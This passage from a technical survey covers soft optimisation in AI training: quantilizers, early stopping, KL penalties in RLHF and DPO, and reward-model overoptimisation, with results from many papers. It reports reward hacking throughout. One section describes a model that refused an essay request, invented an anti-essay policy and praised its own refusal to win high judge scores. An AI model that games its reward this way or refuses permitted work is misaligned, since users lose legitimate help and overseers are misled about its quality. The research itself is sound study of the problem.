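How well a quantilizer works depends on its trusted distribution. If one human attempt in a hundred succeeds at a task, q = 0.01 can be enough to succeed every time. If one in a billion succeeds, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to succeed usually, and the guarantee then limits harm only to about a billion times the harm expected from an ordinary attempt. An unsafe trusted distribution is worse still, because the bound is a multiple of the harm that distribution already causes.

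At such small values of q, a quantilizer may behave like a maximiser. Suppose the trusted distribution produces random bits, which a computer runs as instructions. Each 30-bit instruction has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻³⁰ can select the best one every time. The bound still holds, but it rules out little. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) makes a similar point about language models such as GPT-3. They generate human-like text, so one can model them as quantilizers, but q is then the probability that a person would have written the prompt. That probability is usually tiny, so the bound is weak.

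Repeated decisions also weaken a quantilizer's protection against disaster. Suppose a disaster takes ten unusual moves in a row, and a person makes each one time in ten, so the whole sequence has a probability of one in ten billion. A system that quantilizes each move separately with q = 0.1 could make all ten with certainty. Quantilizing the whole plan with q = 0.1 keeps the probability at one in a billion or less, but it selects far less strongly. If the moves have independent, normally distributed scores, the average total is 17.5 standard deviations of a single move's score when each move is quantilized separately, and about 5.5 when the whole plan is.

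A system that only needs a good enough result might still build a maximiser to get it. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely do this if building a maximiser is rare under the trusted distribution. This also depends on q, because a small enough q can make even a one-in-a-million action likely.

### Setting q from the proxy's reliability

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker, two critics of the idea, asked how the trusted distribution and the threshold should be chosen. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, answers that the distribution should imitate people, or at least contain only behaviour whose outcomes people can evaluate, and that the threshold should be set by measuring how reliable the proxy is.

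A developer can check a learned proxy against human judgements it was not trained on to put an upper limit on its average error over ordinary behaviour. Quantilizing can raise that average error by a factor of at most 1/q. Gillen considers every true objective consistent with the limit on the proxy's error and looks for the behaviour that does best in the worst case. If the limit is on the average distance between the proxy and the true objective, the answer is always a quantilizer. With other measures of error, the best behaviour sometimes also avoids the very highest scores, where the proxy is least reliable.

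This lets the developer derive q from what they know instead of guessing it. But error limits are often loose. Gillen cites a limit for a handwritten-digit classifier that guarantees an error rate below about 16%, when the estimated true rate is 1.8%. If a developer will tolerate a fixed amount of harm, overestimating the error ninefold makes q nine times larger than it needs to be. In the normal-distribution example, raising q from 0.01 to 0.09 lowers the average score from 2.67 to about 1.8 standard deviations.

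Gillen acknowledges that choosing at random makes an agent less useful, and that the method would strongly limit capability until developers have much better ways to learn what people value. He expects people to be tempted to bypass this limit. He also accepts that a quantilizer might build a maximiser as its successor, and suggests a separate penalty on gaining power.

Nobody seems to have a good way to build a quantilizer for demanding tasks. Sampling from the trusted distribution and discarding everything below a threshold takes about 1/q samples for each action, which is manageable when q is 0.01 but impractical when q is one in a billion. Gillen suggests training a model towards a smoothed version of the threshold, with a penalty for leaving the trusted distribution. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one of the people behind a related proposal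 for risk-averse AI called training a quantilizer an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes a quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

A developer without a trusted distribution could instead start from random behaviour, optimise the proxy, and stop before further optimisation lowers the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule from a geometric explanation of why proxies fail.

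The analysis covers tasks with finitely many states and actions. Each policy (a rule for choosing actions) corresponds to a list of numbers for how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Treated as points in space, these lists fill a solid with flat faces. Any reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy's average reward depends only on how far its point lies in that direction. The proxy and the true reward are two directions with an angle between them.

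Optimisation moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, the true reward rises as well, until the point reaches a face of the solid. The point then has to slide along the face, which may lower the true reward while still raising the proxy.

A two-dimensional case shows the effect. Let x range from 0 to 1 and y from 0 to 3, with a proxy of x + 0.5y and a true reward of x − 0.25y. The angle between their gradients is about 41 degrees. Optimising the proxy from (0, 0) moves the point straight along the proxy's gradient until it reaches the boundary at (1, 0.5), where the true reward is 0.875. The point then moves along the boundary to (1, 3), which raises the proxy from 1.25 to 2.5 but lowers the true reward to 0.25.

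The stopping rule is based on how much proxy reward optimisation gains per unit of distance moved. If the developer knows that the angle is at most θ, optimisation should stop when this gain drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. Below that threshold, continuing would lower some true reward consistent with that bound. In the example, the threshold is about 0.73. The first stretch gains 1.12 per unit and the slide up the wall gains only 0.5, so optimisation stops at the wall.

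The same caution loses true reward when the proxy is more accurate than the developer can show. If the true reward were x + 0.1y, it would also lie within 41 degrees of the proxy, and the rule would stop at the same place. Continuing to optimise the proxy would have raised the true reward from 1.05 to 1.3.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how much reward early stopping loses in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated tasks. Across 30,400 combinations of environment, true reward and proxy, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. In the remaining four-fifths of cases, the fully optimised policy was the best one on the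 path, so stopping early could only lose reward.

The guarantee also depends on a correct value for θ. If the developer sets it too low, the result can be as bad as unrestrained optimisation, while too high a value stops the run sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues recommend their methods mainly for cases where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential.

### How much information a safe objective needs

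Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which designers would need an impractical amount of information to write a proxy good enough to avoid the loss of capability from constraint. They study objectives that depend only on outcomes and that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment.

They define a catastrophe as any average performance below a threshold T, which lies between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best result from an uninformed policy, chosen without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the result of skilfully maximising an uninformed objective. For example, a superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal might rearrange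 the world into something unrecognisable.

Their main theorem sets a minimum on the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, meaning the number of bits about the designer's wishes that the proxy carries. To keep a fully capable maximiser above the threshold, the proxy needs at least

(1/α) × D(T‖v) bits.

Here α is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. The number v is the value of maximising an uninformed objective plus half the standard deviation of that result. D(T‖v) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities T and v.

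Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a simple case. Each outcome is safe or unsafe independently of the others, and only a fraction α of outcomes turn out to be attainable. Suppose the outcomes are sorted at random into 1/α groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The agent picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. Since the designer doesn't know in advance which group it will be, the highest-scoring outcome has to be safe in most groups. Getting each group right takes some information, and because the groups are independent, what the designer specifies about one doesn't help with another. The total information needed is therefore the amount for one group times the number of groups.

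Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. Each group then needs about 4 bits, for a total of 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Many photographs are larger than that, so the theorem is alarming only when the numbers are far more extreme. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes.

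The result depends heavily on the independence assumption, under which learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Designers train reward models because people's judgements about some cases do carry over to similar ones. If a 1,000-bit rule determined which outcomes are good, no proxy would need more than 1,000 bits of information about it. A second theorem partly relaxes the assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes, but not at all between clusters. The minimum information needed then depends on how attainable a whole cluster is. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They leave to future work the richer kinds of generalisation that real reward models rely on.

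### The Goldilocks theorem

Marklund and colleagues also ask what a designer can achieve with a proxy that carries too little information to be safe. Their agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and maximises the proxy, with a KL penalty for moving away from that starting policy. They prove that, for any positive information budget, some proxy within the budget and some level of optimisation pressure will beat the uninformed policies on average. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they actually turn out.

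By the covariance rule from earlier, a little pressure helps when the proxy has a positive covariance with true value over the starting policies, which even a very poor proxy can have.

The gain may be tiny. Suppose a designer knows that one of two policies is worth 0.6 and the other 0.5, but not which is which. Choosing at random gives an average of 0.55. A proxy that ranks them correctly 51% of the time carries about 0.0003 bits of information and can raise the average to at most 0.551. The theorem guarantees an improvement of this kind over an uninformed policy for at least one proxy and one strength. It doesn't provide a way to find that proxy or strength, or show that constraint has no downside.

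Too much constraint can lose most of the benefit of a useful proxy. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a robot control model that proposed 75 candidate actions, using a selection rule that favoured those with high predicted scores for safety and task success. Without selection, the robot completed its task safely 43.8% of the time. Moderately soft selection raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection, which was close to choosing at random, lost most of the gain.

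Marklund and colleagues accept that constraining an agent also limits the value it can produce, and they call reducing the risk of catastrophe without losing that value an important open problem. They suggest having the agent keep learning what people want, by taking feedback or asking about outcomes it is unsure of, instead of fixing its objective in advance. Such an agent would not need a proxy that covers every contingency from the start. They have not yet proved when this would be enough to avoid catastrophe.

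## Keeping a model close to its starting point when the reward is learned

Developers who train chatbots on human preferences usually limit optimisation with a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model near its starting point. This makes sense because their proxy for those preferences, a reward model, is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. How much capability is lost to the penalty depends on how far from the starting point the reward model stays accurate.

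### From comparisons to a penalised reward

To build a reward model for summaries, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid people to compare two summaries of the same Reddit post. They took a language model that could already summarise, added a layer that outputs a single score r, and trained it to predict people's choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

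1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)])).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training minimises the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point by giving the human-written reference summaries an average score of 0.

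The KL penalty is then subtracted from the reward, so the model receives r(y) − λ·log[π(y)/π₀(y)] for an answer y. Averaged over the model's own answers, the deduction equals λ times the KL divergence, which gives the penalised objective from earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how implementations spread the deduction over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer, while the reward model's score usually arrives only at the end. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the starting model gave it 0.05, the deduction for that token is λ·log 10, or about 2.3λ. A token that the trained model finds less likely than the starting model did adds a small bonus.

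Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It makes the model less likely to collapse onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The effect of λ depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. Penalty strengths from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

Their tests showed why some limit is necessary. They optimised summarisers against an early reward model at a range of penalty strengths and asked people to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse. With enough optimisation, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

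Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found a similar optimum for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Human ratings were highest when λ was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. A moderate penalty therefore led to better capability on the trained task than no penalty, although the unpenalised run may have been trained past its best point.

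The penalty was less effective at preserving performance on held-out tasks. In the 175-billion-parameter version, reinforcement learning lowered the score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, from 65.9 to 52.0, and on DROP, which also requires arithmetic, from 35.9 to 27.8. Ouyang and colleagues tried heavier penalties on a 1.3-billion-parameter model with the same problem. Even λ = 2, a hundred times the default, did not fully restore the scores, and it significantly lowered the reward. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training worked better, and the large model then scored 69.9 on SQuAD and 33.3 on DROP. The penalty probably fell short because it measures changes only in answers to the training prompts, so it does little to protect behaviour on other kinds of question.

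### Curves from a gold reward model

Human ratings are too expensive for tracing many such curves in detail, so in 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, it labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

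Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

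Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and further from the starting model. In the best-of-n formula, halving β doubles the best possible gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. A developer who switched to the better reward model but kept the old KL limit would get only three-quarters of the gain now available. A KL limit that suits a weak reward model therefore gives up some of the capability that a strong one could provide.

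The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. More comparison data raised the gold score, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped, but repeating the same 2,000 four times didn't. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of the amount of data.

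Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to make the same progress. A model can change its wording in ways that affect neither score but still add to the divergence. A KL limit that works for one method may therefore be much too tight or too loose for another.

### Why the penalty acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In a separate experiment, they added penalties of various strengths while training a 1.2-billion-parameter model against a reward model of the same size. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the run settle closer to the starting model.

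In this experiment, a penalised run moved along the same curve as an unpenalised one but stopped earlier, where further gains in proxy score no longer outweighed the penalty. Saving a checkpoint of the unpenalised model at that point would have given the same gold score. Such a penalty can therefore at best match the best checkpoint of the unpenalised run.

The penalised runs did have higher proxy scores at a given KL divergence. This is expected, because the exact solution to the penalised objective has the highest proxy score of any model with the same divergence. But the higher proxy scores brought no measurable improvement in gold score.

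Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far each update can move the model from its recent versions, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat constrained. If the result holds elsewhere, choosing between a penalty and early stopping is mostly a matter of convenience. A penalised run settles without being stopped, but the developer still needs some measure of true performance to choose λ.

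### A limit set by the comparison data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias supplied the missing formula for data in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026. They assume a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of these responses are admissible as answers. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The starting model picks an admissible response without information about rewards, so its average reward is μ, while the trained model can use the comparisons.

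Let G be the trained model's average true reward minus μ, and K its KL divergence from the starting model. To limit G, take any positive number t and treat t(R − μ) as a score, where R is the true reward of the chosen response. By the earlier solution to the penalised objective with λ = 1, no model's average score minus its KL divergence can exceed log Z. Here Z is the average of exp(score) under the starting model. Because the starting model chooses blindly, its rewards are normally distributed and log Z is at most t²σ²/2. Therefore

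tG − K ≤ t²σ²/2, which gives G ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This is true for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ. Substituting that value gives

G ≤ σ√(2K).

A similar argument gives the limit from data. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and they reveal nothing about the others, whose expected reward is still μ. The trained model therefore cannot beat a rule that always picks the best response that is both admissible and in the data, or settles for μ when none is better. On average, at most 2pM responses meet both conditions. Let Y be the gain from this rule. Since exp(tY) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over those responses, its average is at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Y cannot exceed the logarithm of that quantity, so

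G ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Minimising over t again and combining the two limits gives

G ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

A tighter penalty therefore lowers this ceiling only when the KL budget is below roughly log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and an illustrative p of 0.001, the data limit is log 601, or 6.4 nats.

| KL budget (nats) | Limit from KL alone | Limit from data | Highest possible gain |
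|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0σ | 3.6σ | 1.0σ |
| 2 | 2.0σ | 3.6σ | 2.0σ |
| 4 | 2.8σ | 3.6σ | 2.8σ |
| 6.4 | 3.6σ | 3.6σ | 3.6σ |
| 10 | 4.5σ | 3.6σ | 3.6σ |
| 20 | 6.3σ | 3.6σ | 3.6σ |

Cutting the budget from 20 nats to 6.4 loses none of the possible gain, but cutting it to 2 nats loses 44%. Collecting ten times as much data would raise the data limit only from 3.6σ to 4.2σ, and the developer would need 8.7 nats to reach the new limit.

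A real model may fall well short of these ceilings. The KL limit is fairly tight, because choosing the best of 19 responses by their true reward uses about 2 nats and gains 1.84σ on average, against a ceiling of 2σ. The data limit is less certain. Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve growth of the same general form, but only when p√(2M) is at least 4. In the example it is about 0.8, so their proof does not show that a gain near 3.6σ is possible. With p = 0.001, the condition would require 8 million comparisons.

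Their proof of what is achievable also uses an unusually good proxy, which scores each response at its expected true reward given the data. For every model based only on this data, the average proxy score then equals the average true reward, so maximising the proxy never lowers the expected true reward. The gain levels off once the model has used all the information in the data, but it doesn't fall. With such a proxy, a KL penalty can lower the expected true reward or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. Penalties help in practice because real reward models overrate some answers.

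To test the effect of the amount of training data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public set of chatbot conversations, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data, starting from 600 comparisons. They then used each proxy to select among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score it reached at any selection strength.

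For the smallest proxy, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Random preference noise, which changed about a third of the labels, reduced the fit of √(log M) to about 95–96%. The results clearly favour slow growth, but they support the exact formula less clearly, since log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy. With noiseless labels, tests on the two larger proxies favoured √(log M) over log M.

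This is better evidence about the value of data than about how much a KL penalty can lower the gold score. Each data point comes from the best selection strength, so the fits don't measure the loss from a tighter KL limit. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a language model on the rewards. They chose among existing responses, using best-of-n and the exponential tilting that solves the penalised objective, and their best-of-n tests stopped at about 8 nats. Reinforcement learning can produce much larger divergences, such as the KL divergence of 250 for one summariser tested by Stiennon and colleagues.

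A developer also cannot use the formula to calculate a safe budget, because p is a simplified measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts, and nobody knows its value for a real reward model. Assuming that rewards are normally distributed is another simplification, and staying close in KL protects much less if a proxy's errors have heavy tails.

### Training directly on comparisons

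Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution to the penalised objective gives r(y) = λ·log[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only differences in reward, so developers can train the language model itself to predict the comparisons. In DPO, λ still sets the strength of the penalty.

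Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summarising task. Models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained at seven penalty strengths, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted this curve well. With weak penalties, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO.

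One reason is that DPO's loss involves only answers in the dataset. In the three-answer example from earlier, suppose the only data are two comparisons between A and B, and each wins once. Since A and B start out equally likely, the loss is lowest whenever they remain so. A model that gives the bad answer C 98% of the time, and A and B 1% each, therefore has the same loss as the starting model, even though its KL divergence from that model is 3.7 nats. An explicit KL penalty on the model's own answers would penalise that change. Rafailov and colleagues found in a small simulation that all three methods moved probability towards sequences missing from the training data.

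They also tried penalising length, because models trained with DPO tend to write longer and longer answers. This is closer to a targeted penalty, since length is a known way to exploit such comparisons. The penalty shifted the curve of win rate against KL divergence, but the win rate still rose and then fell, because length was only one of the available exploits. At small divergences, the length-penalised model did worse than the ordinary one.

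### Penalties against language-model judges

Many developers now use a language model as the judge instead of a conventional reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with such judges. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave each answer a score from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate its scores. The largest of these, with 14 billion parameters, agreed closely with the gold judge (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

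Close agreement between the training judge and the gold judge on existing answers did not prevent reward hacking. When Liu and colleagues trained language models against judges that gave a score without reasoning first, the training judge's scores approached the maximum while the gold judge's scores collapsed. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and collapsed later, but they still collapsed.

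They then trained Llama-3.1-8B against the 14-billion-parameter judge with KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All four runs showed reward hacking similar to that of the run without a penalty. This shows only that no weight in this range was enough, since a strong enough penalty would have prevented reward hacking by holding the model at its starting point. A heavier penalty might also have kept the model from improving. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *ARMOR* that, on checkable mathematics problems, weights up to 0.1 only delayed the decline and a weight of 1 stopped the model improving.

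Another result from Liu and colleagues casts doubt on gold scores. Models trained against judges that reasoned before scoring also scored very well with the gold judge, but the researchers read more than 100 of the outputs and found a systematic trick. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, one model refused, invented a policy against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge rated this highly. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

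### Improving the proxy instead

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits the damage from a faulty proxy but does not fix the proxy. A better proxy can raise the true reward at every distance from the starting model, so that the developer no longer has to choose between overoptimisation and a heavy penalty.

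Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared these options in a version of the gold-model experiment with openly available models. They made a quarter of the preference labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human annotators. With a single reward model, only a KL weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimisation, but that weight also significantly lowered the final gold score.

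They then trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. One method gave each answer the lowest of the five scores. Another took the average and subtracted a penalty that grew with the disagreement between the five. Without a KL penalty, both methods reduced overoptimisation in reinforcement learning but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, a twentieth of the weight needed with a single reward model, stopped the overoptimisation with no notable loss in gold score.

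Coste and colleagues say this does not reduce performance. The result makes sense, because a penalty on disagreement is more targeted than a KL penalty. It lowers the score of an answer that one reward model overrates, but not of an answer that all five rate highly, however far that answer is from the starting model's usual behaviour. The evidence is limited to a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, with three training seeds in the main comparison and no set threshold for how much loss would be acceptable. Reward models trained on the same data can share an error, and a penalty on disagreement would miss it.

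Another approach updates the reward model as the language model changes. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), tuning the KL weight raised the gold score of ordinary PPO, but correcting and retraining the reward model during the run raised it further. The retrained reward model also gave higher gold scores at the same KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues could not achieve with the penalty alone. Updating the reference model can also help. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically resetting it worked better than weakening the KL penalty.

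## When closeness is the wrong constraint

A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely a behaviour becomes, so a very rare behaviour can become far more common while adding little to the penalty. If the probability of a disastrous answer rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats. If the model instead has two equally good and equally likely ways to begin an answer and settles on one of them, the divergence is 0.69 nats, more than eight times as much, even though this change harms no one.

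A limit of 0.08 nats would therefore rule out the harmless change but still allow the disaster one time in a hundred. It would also cap real improvement at 0.4 standard deviations, by the earlier √(2K) bound for normally distributed rewards.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail at any strength. They treat the proxy score as the true value plus an error, and suppose that the error is *heavy-tailed*. This means that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as t grows, so enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so. The argument has four steps:

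1. Choose a high threshold t, and let q be the probability that the starting model gives an answer with an error above t.
2. Construct a new model that gives such answers a fraction c/t of the time and otherwise behaves like the starting model.
3. The average error rises by about c or more, because a fraction c/t of the answers now have errors above t.
4. The KL divergence is at most (c/t) × log(1/q). With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so this product approaches zero as t increases.

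Since c can be any number, there is a model with as high a proxy score and as small a divergence as we like. For example, suppose the chance that the scorer overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t², for t ≥ 1. Errors above t average 2t, so a model that gives answers with such errors 5/t of the time gains about 10 points.

| Threshold t | Starting model's share of answers above t | New model's share | Rise in average proxy score | KL divergence (nats) |
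|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 9.9 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200 | 10.0 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 | 10.0 | 0.0049 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20,000 | 10.0 | 0.0006 |

If the errors are unrelated to true value, the average true value in every row is the same as at the start. A stronger penalty doesn't help, because even with λ = 1,000 the deduction in the last row is only 0.6 points, against a gain of 10. Yet a limit of 0.0006 nats would restrict any real improvement to 0.035 standard deviations. The developer would give up almost all the capability that training could add and still have an inflated proxy score.

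"Catastrophic" here means that the optimised model is no better than the starting model, though it need not be worse. The model in the last row behaves normally 19,999 times in 20,000.

Light-tailed errors are much less of a problem. If the errors follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, raising that average by 10 takes at least 7.6 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when the true value and the error are both light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. For instance, if both are normal with equal spread, K nats of optimisation raise each by √K standard deviations, so any penalty reduces capability without preventing harm.

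Whether the error is independent of the true value matters a great deal. In one example, the error averages zero at every level of true value, but it varies widely when the true value is between −1 and 1 and is always zero elsewhere. The highest scores then come from mediocre answers that the scorer happens to overrate, so no amount of selection pushes the average true value above 1.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for random text and for ordinary chatbot answers looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. The best they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, but the theorem probably doesn't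 apply to these reward models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the overoptimisation seen in earlier experiments came from errors that depend on true value. They note that training with a fixed penalty need not find the low-divergence exploits, since other language models score highly too.

### A starting model that only imitates

A KL penalty also relies on the starting model being safe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a starting model that learned to predict the actions of trusted people. Suppose those people would never take some action, but the starting model gives it a small probability because it saw limited data. A trained model that takes the action as often as the starting model does has zero KL divergence from the starting model but infinite KL divergence from the people.

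The gap is widest in new situations. An ideal Bayesian imitator averages over many hypotheses about how people behave and gives simpler ones more weight. One hypothesis is that people will act as usual until some event that has never happened, and then do whatever maximises the reward. No record of past behaviour is evidence against it. If it has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, an agent can follow it exactly with a total divergence of at most 20 × log 2, or 13.9 nats, however long the agent runs. An agent that made routine improvements would reach the same total after 1,000 actions if each added 0.014 nats of divergence.

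More data raises the safe limit extremely slowly, because simple but unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues accept that current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way. But when they fine-tuned a language model with a penalty for diverging from Mixtral-8x7B, the agent exploited Mixtral's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet build the ideal version.

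### More caution before training, more hacking after

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that staying closer to the original model in one stage of training can increase reward hacking in the next. They used DPO to train Qwen3-14B on a fixed set of preference comparisons at three penalty strengths, then trained each version by reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems. The proxy was the average score of three small reward models, and the true score was exact-answer accuracy.

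Sahoo and colleagues measure damage by dividing each score by its starting value, subtracting the true result from the proxy result, and adding up the positive differences over the run. The total was 31.1 with the weakest DPO penalty (0.31), 43.0 with the middle one (1.0) and 145.8 with the strongest (2.38). They explain that a heavy penalty makes the model's answers less varied, concentrating them where the reward models disagree and are easier to exploit.

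The evidence for this is weak. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The penalty in the second stage also grew with the DPO setting, so the runs differed in more than their starting points. The models' entropy, a measure of how varied their word choices are, ranged only from 0.81 to 0.82. The proof in the appendix implies that a stronger penalty raises entropy, but the proposed explanation depends on entropy falling.

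The damage measure is also unstable. It was negative for most of the training, which means accuracy had grown proportionally more than the proxy score, and it reached −3 million in the run with the weakest penalty. A number that large would arise if the first accuracy measurement was zero, because the formula would then divide by about one ten-millionth. The result is a reason to test conservative starting points before trusting them, but it does little to establish that they make hacking worse.

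### Penalising unfamiliar situations

A different measure of distance can give a guarantee about the true reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that people choose proxies that seem to work for the behaviour they have in mind. They require only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation, ρ, over the states and actions the starting policy visits. They define reward hacking more narrowly than usual, as optimising such a proxy until the true reward falls below the starting policy's.

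Let u be the proxy reward and v the true reward, each measured in standard deviations from its average under the starting policy. Then

u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) × w,

where w is an error with a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with v. When the policy changes, the average of w can move by at most √χ². Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, the average of π/π₀ over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. Rearranging gives

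gain in v ≥ [gain in u − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)] / ρ.

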